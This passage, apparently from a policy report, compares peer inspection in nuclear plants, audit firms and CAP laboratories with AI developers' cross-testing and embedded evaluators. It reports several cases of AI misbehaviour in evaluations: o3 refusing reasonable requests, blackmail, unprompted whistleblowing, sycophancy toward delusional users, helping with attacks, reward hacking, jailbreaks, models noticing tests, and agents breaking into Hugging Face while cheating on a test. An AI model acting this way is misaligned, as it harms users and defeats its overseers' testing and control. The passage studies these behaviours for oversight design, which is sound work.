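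The companies had a strong reason to judge each other strictly, because they feared above all that one more serious accident could shut down everybody's reactors. They also had little reason to judge unfairly, because for much of INPO's history most of them sold electricity in separate territories and had few customers to win from a rival's bad grade.

Peer criticism alone wasn't always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and its two top executives soon left. INPO had already reported the problem, but its judgement had much more force once the regulator had closed the plant.

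INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how often its grades are right. American nuclear safety improved greatly after 1979, but the government also tightened regulation in those years, and nobody can cleanly separate INPO's effect from that of regulation.

### When rivalry or reciprocity distorts the findings

The danger with the strongest evidence is that reviewers may depend on the goodwill of the organization they review. Audit firms dropped reviewers who gave them bad opinions, and the reviewers they chose were more lenient than the public inspectors who came later. An independent body can prevent most of this problem by assigning the reviewers and selecting the records they examine.

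Reciprocity should matter most in a small group whose members expect to deal with each other again, but there is less evidence for it. The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, so nobody could measure how much harm this would have done. Such a ban is also less useful when there are few possible reviewers. If only the five largest audit firms could review one another, a firm that reviewed one rival would still know that one of the other three would review it. Permanent staff on the team, as at INPO, are a better safeguard because they have no laboratory or plant of their own to protect.

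Competitors are most likely to be unfairly harsh when the verdict is public and customers can easily switch to the reviewer. Audit reviews met both conditions, and competitors were harsher, though probably mostly because they knew more. Giving those under review the right to challenge each finding with documents is a sensible safeguard, because it protects them from invented faults without excluding the best-informed reviewers. CAP's laboratories have this right, but they need it less because their findings are secret.

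Competitors can be stricter with each other when one's failure would hurt the rest, but only if they expect serious faults to become public. Nuclear operators have this incentive because a reactor accident is impossible to hide. A wrong potassium result usually harms one patient, who may never learn the cause, so one laboratory's faults rarely damage its competitors. Pathologists therefore have less selfish reason than nuclear operators to be strict with each other, so CAP needs more outside checking.

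CAP's laboratories can't choose their inspectors, but they can switch to another accreditor, such as COLA or the Joint Commission. CAP could compare how often laboratories leave after severe inspections and after mild ones. If heavily cited laboratories left twice as often, just as the audit firms changed reviewers twice as often after harsh reviews, CAP would face the pressure to be lenient that its individual inspectors have largely avoided.

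## What happened when AI developers tested each other's models

Competing AI developers have publicly tried something like peer inspection once. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. As with CAP's volunteers and the audit firms, the evaluators did the same kind of work as the people they were evaluating, but for a competitor. However, they tested only the models and did not visit the companies that made them.

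Most of the tests were alignment evaluations, which examine how a model tends to behave, not only what it can do. Researchers testing a capability might check whether a model can draw up an investment plan, while those evaluating alignment might tell it to move a retired customer into risky products that pay the firm high fees and see whether it agrees. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) called the science of such tests "new and far from mature" in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which reports Anthropic's half of the results. One difficulty is that a model may refuse a bad request at first and give way later. In November 2026, Anthropic was still urging developers to test whole conversations instead of single prompts, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

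### Models, access and safeguards

Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with reasoning switched on. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already available to the public.

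The testers reached the models through an API, the connection that outside programmers use to send prompts to a model. ChatGPT and Anthropic's own products add instructions and filters, so the results don't show directly what an ordinary user would have seen. Both companies also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. This did not remove any caution the models had learned in training.

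The two developers did not have quite equal access to each other's models. OpenAI (2025) quoted passages of Claude's private reasoning in its half of the results, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's top reasoning model, because it didn't work well with Anthropic's testing tools.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic automated most of its testing. A version of Claude Opus 4 received one of 250 short scenario descriptions, invented the details and played the part of the user. Claude Opus 4 then scored the tested model's behaviour, usually without being told which model it was judging. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 conversations of 80 turns. Anthropic's researchers read Claude's summaries and reviewed some of the results themselves.

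The most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including planning violent attacks and making illegal drugs, if the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) encouraged them to cooperate. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same requests, but less fully, and it usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

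In one conversation, Claude posed as a partner in a wealth management firm and asked GPT-4.1 to increase the fees the firm earned from a 68-year-old widow who had said she was worried about volatile markets. GPT-4.1 proposed cutting her fixed-income investments from 45 to 15 per cent of her savings and putting all her cash into riskier products. Claude's summary described fees rising by more than three percentage points, from about 0.97 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.2 per cent, but the difference between those figures is 1.6 to 2.2 points. In the transcript, GPT-4.1 had projected that other charges would bring the rise to three points. The advice was just as bad either way, but the error is a reason for someone to check automatic summaries against the transcripts.

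Anthropic also found sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in models from both companies. Only o3 seemed largely free of it. In the most serious cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who appeared to be delusional. The model usually disagreed at first and suggested that the user seek help, but became supportive after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3 advised a simulated cancer patient on gathering evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, without ever raising the possibility of paranoia. Anthropic treated its sycophancy scores as useful only for comparing models, not as rates, because they depended heavily on which scenarios Claude had explored.

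o3 cooperated least with misuse, but it also refused too much. In these deliberately extreme scenarios, it clearly refused reasonable requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In one conversation, o3 was playing a cybersecurity assistant and refused to review a routine document.

### What OpenAI found

Claude did well in OpenAI's tests of how closely models follow the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions. In one test, the system prompt contained a password that the model had to keep secret while users tried to trick it into telling them. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000. Claude was also the best at following the system prompt when a user pressed it to do something else.

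Claude did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its own rules. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, making roughly 1,200 prompts. Claude was weakest when simply asked how people had done something harmful in the past, which it would treat as a history question and answer. It also answered a few forbidden questions that weren't disguised.

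The models differed most in how often they refused to answer factual questions. OpenAI asked short factual questions and did not let the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models nearly always tried. As a result, OpenAI's models gave more correct answers but also more hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. When the Claude models and o3 did answer, they were right about equally often.

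The better approach depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Another refuses 70 of them, then gets 12 right and 18 wrong. Both are right 40 per cent of the time when they answer. The second model gives 28 fewer correct answers and 42 fewer false ones, so the first is more useful only if a false answer does less than two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good (28 ÷ 42). That might be true in a pub quiz but is very unlikely in medicine. OpenAI agreed that refusing was better than being wrong, but thought Claude refused so often that it became less useful.

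Both companies also tested whether models would evade oversight in simulated tasks. Neither found a clear difference between the two developers' models after accounting for differences in the models' abilities and the test conditions.

### What a rival's tests added

Anthropic's tests exposed some behaviour, including sycophancy, that OpenAI had not been reporting. OpenAI published its first sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5 in early August 2025, after Anthropic had finished testing the older models. OpenAI said it had already been working hard on the problem, so the results probably didn't surprise it, but they gave outsiders a comparison that OpenAI had not provided.

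Whistleblowing is another example. Anthropic had previously reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing without being told to, and it found that OpenAI's models occasionally did so too. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water during a drought and emailed reporters when executives tried to restore the supply to luxury hotels at the expense of slums. Anthropic was concerned by such behaviour because a model might misread the evidence and accuse innocent people. OpenAI listed whistleblowing among several areas outside its usual priorities, and it read Anthropic's results generously, describing tests of this kind as further confirmation that its models behaved well in unfamiliar situations.

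In Anthropic's test of excessive caution, Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever refused unreasonably, and o3 did so most often. In OpenAI's factual tests, Claude refused far more than o3. These results are compatible because declining a harmless task is different from declining to guess a date. But anyone who read only one company's results would have gotten the wrong idea of which models refuse too much.

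Neither company identified a serious fault that it didn't already know about. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. Bowman and colleagues wrote, only in general terms, that OpenAI's work had taught them about limitations in Claude. The exercise is therefore evidence that rivals choose different things to measure, but weaker evidence that they discover what a developer has missed.

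### What unfamiliarity distorted

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software it had built for Claude. When a scenario involved using a tool, such as searching files, the software put the request into the text of the conversation instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations, most often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic attributed the errors to its own software, and thought they made its most complicated scenarios hard to interpret but had little effect on the sycophancy and misuse results.

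OpenAI had a similar problem with its automatic grader. In one jailbreak test, the user was a landlord who disliked children, old people and disabled people and wanted a professional way to turn them away. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which gave the arguably more helpful reply of telling the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini.

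Trying to make a comparison fair could also distort the result. OpenAI lets its customers add a "developer message", a separate layer of instructions that Claude doesn't have, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison. GPT-4.1 then did poorly on a test that required it to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer. With a developer message, it scored above 0.75 and o3 scored above 0.98. The comparison therefore made OpenAI's models look worse than they would have been for a customer who used the feature.

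Some tests were harder on the tester's own models. OpenAI had built several of its tests by attacking its own models and keeping the prompts that worked, so Claude faced prompts selected for their success against OpenAI's models. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios, in which a model could threaten a fictional person, around Claude's known weaknesses, and had to change them for OpenAI's reasoning models. In the changed version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent, but these rates are not fairly comparable with Claude's because the scenarios differed.

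A company's own software probably favours its own models, while tests it has built from those models' past failures probably count against them. The published results don't show which effect was larger. Both companies therefore warned readers against precise comparisons. Anthropic added that it didn't know how many problems its tests had missed, or how many they had caused that would rarely occur in real use.

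Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews of each other's models show little sign of the harshness that competing audit firms showed each other. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, and OpenAI praised Claude where it did well. However, the companies reviewed each other directly, which the AICPA did not allow audit firms to do. Each also knew that the other was about to publish, and they shared results beforehand to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. One round of reviews isn't enough to tell whether they were scrupulous or a little lenient.

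### Compared with a CAP inspection

| | CAP inspection | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers examined | A working laboratory, its staff and two years of records | Six released models |
| Standard | One checklist, which the laboratory sees in advance | Each company's own tests |
| Choice of tester | CAP assigns the team leader | The companies agreed to test each other |
| Findings | Confidential | Published by both companies |
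| Correction | CAP requires it, with documents for serious faults | Each developer decided for itself |
| Decision | A CAP committee grants or withholds accreditation | None |

The exercise was closer to proficiency testing than to an inspection, because the testers could see a model's wrong answers but not the reasons for them. Anthropic's staff could establish that GPT-4.1 helped with dangerous requests, but they couldn't ask who at OpenAI had approved its release, what the company's own tests had found, or whether an employee had objected. A CAP team leader would at least have interviewed the laboratory's director. The models were also on the market by then, so any fault the testers found might already have affected users.

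Model testing also shares a weakness with proficiency testing, where a laboratory may take special care over a sample it knows is a test. OpenAI found that some reasoning models inferred during a scenario that they were probably being tested, which may have changed their behavior.

Using their own tests let the companies look for problems that a common list might have missed, but it left them with no pass mark and no way to say whether a model was good enough. CAP teams all work from the same requirements, though they may interpret them differently. OpenAI thought that more standard tools would make another exchange easier, and suggested that government institutes in the United States and Britain could help. But with a shared list, a developer could train a model to do well on the published prompts without making it behave better elsewhere.

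Publishing the results was a clear advantage over CAP's system. Readers could see examples of the failures, and of the grader's mistakes, and judge how serious they were. The companies also needed confidentiality less than CAP does, since testing a model through an API doesn't require winning a supervisor's trust. The same openness may be harder to keep when outsiders work inside a company. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described how both developers had sought control over what such evaluators could publish.

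The biggest difference was that CAP's reviewers judge a laboratory's corrections, while nobody judged the developers' corrections. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to GPT-5, which it said was much better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.1 showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Both claims may well be true, but the two companies published no retests of each other's new models, so each claim rests on the developer's own assessment.

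No outside body could require more than that, or take a model off the market because of the test results. Later plans wouldn't necessarily change this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a standards body that the three competitors would run without government oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that developers that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

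### The second exchange that nearly happened

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had nearly agreed to a formal version of the exercise. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data.

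Accounts of what happened to the deal differ. Rai described negotiations that were still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), a commentary for investors, claimed that the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. The word "neared" in the original headline fits either version. No signed agreement or second joint exercise seems to have become public by early December 2026.

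A binding contract would have made cross-testing less dependent on goodwill, as CAP's requirement that laboratories supply inspection teams did for peer inspection. But the proposed terms would have kept most of the limits of the 2025 tests. Testers would still have seen only models that were already on sale. The promise not to keep data could also have caused trouble if it covered transcripts, because testers need them to defend findings that the developer disputes. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* contrasts the plan with proposals to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

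Anthropic had never expected to run many coordinated tests with other developers. In 2025 it wrote that they took a lot of organizing and often required experience with the other company's models. It preferred to release its test materials for anyone to use. Anyone with API access can then test a rival's model without a contract, but the rival has no obligation to relax its filters or explain how its model handles tools.

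Newer models have overtaken the six that the companies tested. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were released before the results were published, so the findings already applied to the previous generation. By December 2026 the companies' models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the percentages from 2025 are weak evidence of how these behave.

Some recent comparisons come from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests models from many developers. One of its tests measures reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures can't show whether the faults of 2025 remain, because reward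 hacking is a different problem from sycophancy or help with misuse. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, but it still placed an Nvidia model among the worst performers.

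## What would and would not carry over to AI developers

While negotiating a second exchange of tests, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to admit evaluators who work for neither company. These evaluators resemble CAP's inspectors more than the 2025 testers did, because they can see some of a company's records and talk to its staff.

### Outside auditing in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam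 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same", according to The Guardian's *We must slow the pace*.

Anthropic acted on its promise within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators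 with less access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI has offered less. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. thezvi thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors but had given them nothing like an employee's access. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A CAP laboratory can't decide which technologists the inspectors question, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"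 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to and often approves the members of their teams.

Both companies have also signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. It encourages developers to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the auditors, what they could see or whom they would report to. OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

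Illinois made audits compulsory for some AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models. A developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawmakers delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028, the Daily Herald reports.

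Other governments have done less. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would be a first step towards accrediting them. A federal executive order of June 2026 asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days.

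### Rivals, independent evaluators or government

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for AI developers to test each other's models when OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 test results (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). The exercise partly supports him, since Anthropic's tests covered behaviour that OpenAI had not been reporting. But testing a model is a much smaller job than inspecting the company that made it, and no developer seems to have offered to let a competitor's staff carry out such an inspection.

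Amodei and Altman would prefer to have independent evaluators in their own offices. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. METR has asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on its access. A nonprofit evaluator has no competing model to sell, but it needs money, and the developers choose who reviews them. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two companies already run a joint business, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Their concern is reasonable, since audit firms that chose their own reviewers tended to get more favorable opinions.

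Amodei also wants government to back the auditors. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft, according to The Decoder. This fits his September promise because he expects laws to take time and wants voluntary arrangements to run alongside them. The Illinois legislature also wants compulsory audits, but it lets each developer hire its own auditor. A developer that dislikes one audit could presumably look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

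### Five possible peers instead of thousands

With about 8,500 laboratories, CAP can usually find an inspection team with no recent connection to the laboratory it visits. AI developers couldn't do this for long. Suppose there are five of them, A to E, and in each round every developer inspects one rival and receives one inspection. Each has four possible inspectors, so there are

5 × 4 = 20

possible inspections. A round uses five of them, so a rota without repeats lasts for four rounds.

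| Round | A inspects | B inspects | C inspects | D inspects | E inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 2 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 3 | E | A | B | C | D |
| 4 | D | E | A | B | C |

Every inspection in round 3 reverses one from round 1, and every inspection in round 4 reverses one from round 2. For example, A inspects B in round 1, and B inspects A in round 3. If the developers adopted the audit profession's ban on two firms reviewing each other, they could use each of the ten pairs only once and would run out of pairs after two rounds.

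The developers could adopt a weaker rule that forbids return visits only in the very next round. They could follow it indefinitely by repeating the order in the table, but every inspector would still know exactly when to expect the return visit. With a round every six months, it would come a year later. On CAP's two-year cycle, it would come four years later, and the whole rota would take eight years. On that cycle, a laboratory with 100 others to draw on could go 200 years without seeing the same inspectors twice.

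People also move between the few companies. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had previously worked at OpenAI. A researcher inspecting a rival may therefore be inspecting a former or future employer. Developers could copy CAP's ban on discussing jobs during an inspection, but they couldn't stop a researcher from thinking about where she might want to work next.

### No common checklist

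CAP's inspectors all work from the same requirements, so they can disagree about a particular one, whereas AI evaluators mostly agree on a scope with each developer separately. OpenAI wrote in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it hoped its advice would help inform "emerging standards", so it evidently didn't think the field had settled on any.

The Illinois law doesn't fully solve this. Each large developer must publish its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a way to make developers demonstrate that their processes work as intended. Such audits are useful, but a developer that promises little in its framework may pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

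Developers could probably agree on procedures before they agree on how a model should behave. A requirement written in CAP's style might be: "The developer investigates every incident in which a model exceeds its authorised limits." The evidence would be the incident log and the transcripts for a sample of incidents. An inspector could pick one incident and follow it from the first alert to the change in training or safeguards meant to prevent another. CAP's inspectors follow a blood specimen in a similar way.

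Requirements about the model itself are harder to write. A laboratory either reports the potassium level in a proficiency sample correctly or it doesn't, but nobody has an equally firm standard for how often a model may flatter a user before it fails. If developers waited to agree on one, they might never start. CAP's first checklist was reportedly only ten pages long, and AI developers could begin with something similarly short.

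### Trade secrets and competition law

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share this information when there is a strong enough reason. The METR team works under binding agreements, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Since Anthropic doesn't routinely share its models' architecture with METR, it would be unlikely to show it to OpenAI's employees.

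A hospital laboratory risks less than an AI developer when a competitor inspects it, because it often runs its tests on instruments that the competitor can buy too. An AI developer may have to reveal a trade secret to explain a fault. Suppose a model has learned to cheat because of how its developer rewards it during training. An inspector needs to know the reward method to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem, but an inspector from a rival company could also copy the method.

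Evaluators can't avoid this by reading only what developers publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports, noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models.

Secrecy also affects what employees feel able to tell inspectors. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.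 If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo is allowed to tell its readers so.

Competition law raises a different problem. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He was writing about coordinated limits on the pace of AI progress, and a safety inspection should be easier to defend. But an inspector might learn a competitor's prices, release dates or plans for new data centres, and both companies could then use that knowledge to compete less. CAP's ban on business questions would help prevent this. Five established developers could also write requirements so expensive that a sixth couldn't afford to meet them, which is a reason not to let the developers control the checklist.

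### Models change faster than laboratories

CAP's two-year cycle works fairly well because a laboratory may use the same blood analyser throughout. If an AI developer released a major model every three months, it would release eight between visits, and users might have moved on from most of them before anyone inspected the records. Even with annual audits like those in Illinois, the developer would release four models between visits.

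A visit at each release would still miss some dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The harm happened during testing, so an inspector who arrived at release would have been too late. Illinois does require developers' frameworks to cover risks from using models internally.

There is also much more material to review at an AI developer than at a laboratory. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days. CAP might spend 12 person-days inspecting a large laboratory. The researchers had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

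METR's team at Anthropic has far more time than a CAP inspection team. Six people working 220 days a year provide 1,320 person-days, or 110 times as many as a CAP team of 12 provides in one day. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, still thinks six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He may be right, but continuous presence suits AI development much better than a visit every two years. CAP's procedures for the time between visits would carry over more easily than the visits themselves, particularly the self-inspections and the notices telling staff how to complain.

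### What happens after a bad report

No outside evaluator of an AI developer is backed by a threat comparable to the loss of a federal certificate. Anthropic can carry on as before even if METR publishes a damning report about it, much as the Peach Bottom nuclear plant did until the federal regulator shut it down.

The Illinois law will change this a little by letting the state's attorney general seek up to $3 million per violation. For the smallest developer that the audit rule covers, with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation would be just under 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a developer might fear the publicity more than the fine, but the threat is still much weaker than that of stopping a laboratory from testing.

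Courts can also act, usually after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. An embedded evaluator can help a willing developer, but it takes someone with legal power to make an unwilling one hold a model back.

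### One design built from CAP's parts

The following design is an inference from what worked and failed in laboratories, audit firms and nuclear plants. Nobody seems to have proposed it as a whole.

An independent body would employ about 30 inspectors and keep six of them at each of five developers all year. These inspectors would lead every inspection. Twice a year, three specialists from one rival developer would join each team for two weeks, following the rota above. The body would choose the specialists, who would answer to its team leader instead of their own managers during the inspection.

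The specialists would test unreleased models on the developer's premises and question its researchers with one of the body's permanent inspectors present. They would read incident records after the permanent inspectors had removed details of the architecture, training methods and business plans. If a specialist suspected that the training method had caused a fault, she would write down what to look for, and a permanent inspector would check the file for it. This is slower than letting her read the file herself, and the inspector may misunderstand what he finds, but it uses some of her knowledge without revealing the method to her employer.

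Everyone would work from one checklist, which would begin with a few dozen requirements about procedures. The body would keep secret tests and change them regularly so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Each inspector would send findings directly to the body, including any the team leader wanted to drop. The developer's staff could contact the body without asking permission, as laboratory workers can contact CAP.

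A separate panel would make the decision, as at CAP, but no current employee of any AI developer could sit on it. The inspected developer could challenge any finding with documents that predate the visit. The panel would publish its verdict, the number of serious faults and whether the developer had corrected them. It would leave out details that could help an attacker.

Other evaluators, perhaps from a nonprofit or a government institute, would repeat part of each inspection within two weeks, without seeing the first team's findings. Ten inspections a year are too few for reliable statistics. Even if the first teams missed a serious fault in one inspection out of five on average, and the second teams caught every miss, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of finding no misses in a year (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The second evaluators should therefore also plant invented incidents in the developer's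 logs, with the chief executive's agreement, and count how many the first team finds. Unlike CMS's rate of disparity, that count wouldn't look good merely because serious faults were rare.

| Part | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent inspectors lead | Volunteers get little practice and may defer to their own boss | Finding 30 people who could earn more at a developer |
| Rival specialists join | Full-time inspectors may fall behind current methods | 60 person-days a year from each developer, and some risk to secrets |
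| The body sets the rota | Audit firms shopped for kinder reviewers | The best-qualified rival may have to wait its turn |
| Shared checklist and secret tests | Each developer answers only to its own promises, or trains for the test | Constant revision, and arguments over what to include |
| Separate panel | A rival could gain from a harsh verdict, or hope for mercy in return | Slower decisions by people who weren't there |
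| Repeat checks | A report doesn't reveal what its inspectors left out | More outsiders with access to secrets |

If each of the 30 permanent inspectors cost $500,000 a year in salary and expenses, the total would be $15 million a year, or $3 million per developer. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years. Its share of the inspectors' cost would be about 1.5 per cent of its annual safety spending, excluding the panel and repeat checks. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers, but it could be for a small one. A levy proportional to revenue would help small developers, and Illinois already plans to charge developers proportional fees for running its law.

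### What critics would still object to

The developers would still pay for their own inspection, and they could cut off funding after a dispute, as the accountants' society did with its oversight board. A mandatory levy would prevent that, but only a government can impose one.

Critics could also say that all five developers share an interest in reassuring the public. A specialist from one may be willing to embarrass another, but much less willing to report a fault that her own company's models also have. The rota would not fix this, and the secret tests would help only if the independent body had thought to look for the fault. The design also would not stop a developer from hiding records, as Maryland General apparently did, although people who are there all year have a better chance of noticing.

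Without a regulator, the panel could publish a bad verdict but couldn't keep a model off the market. The design might even make matters worse if a reassuring verdict persuaded legislators that they needn't act. AI developers may be hoping to prevent legislation this way, as CAP's founders were.

The hardest objection to answer is that using specialists from rival developers may not be worth the trouble. An independent body could instead hire people who have recently left the developers. They would know almost as much, and they wouldn't take secrets back to a competing employer. Their knowledge would go out of date, perhaps within a year or two, but the body could keep hiring. To settle whether the rivals' specialists are needed, the body could record which serious faults only they found. If they had found hardly any after the first four rounds, the body should stop inviting them and keep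 the rest of the design.
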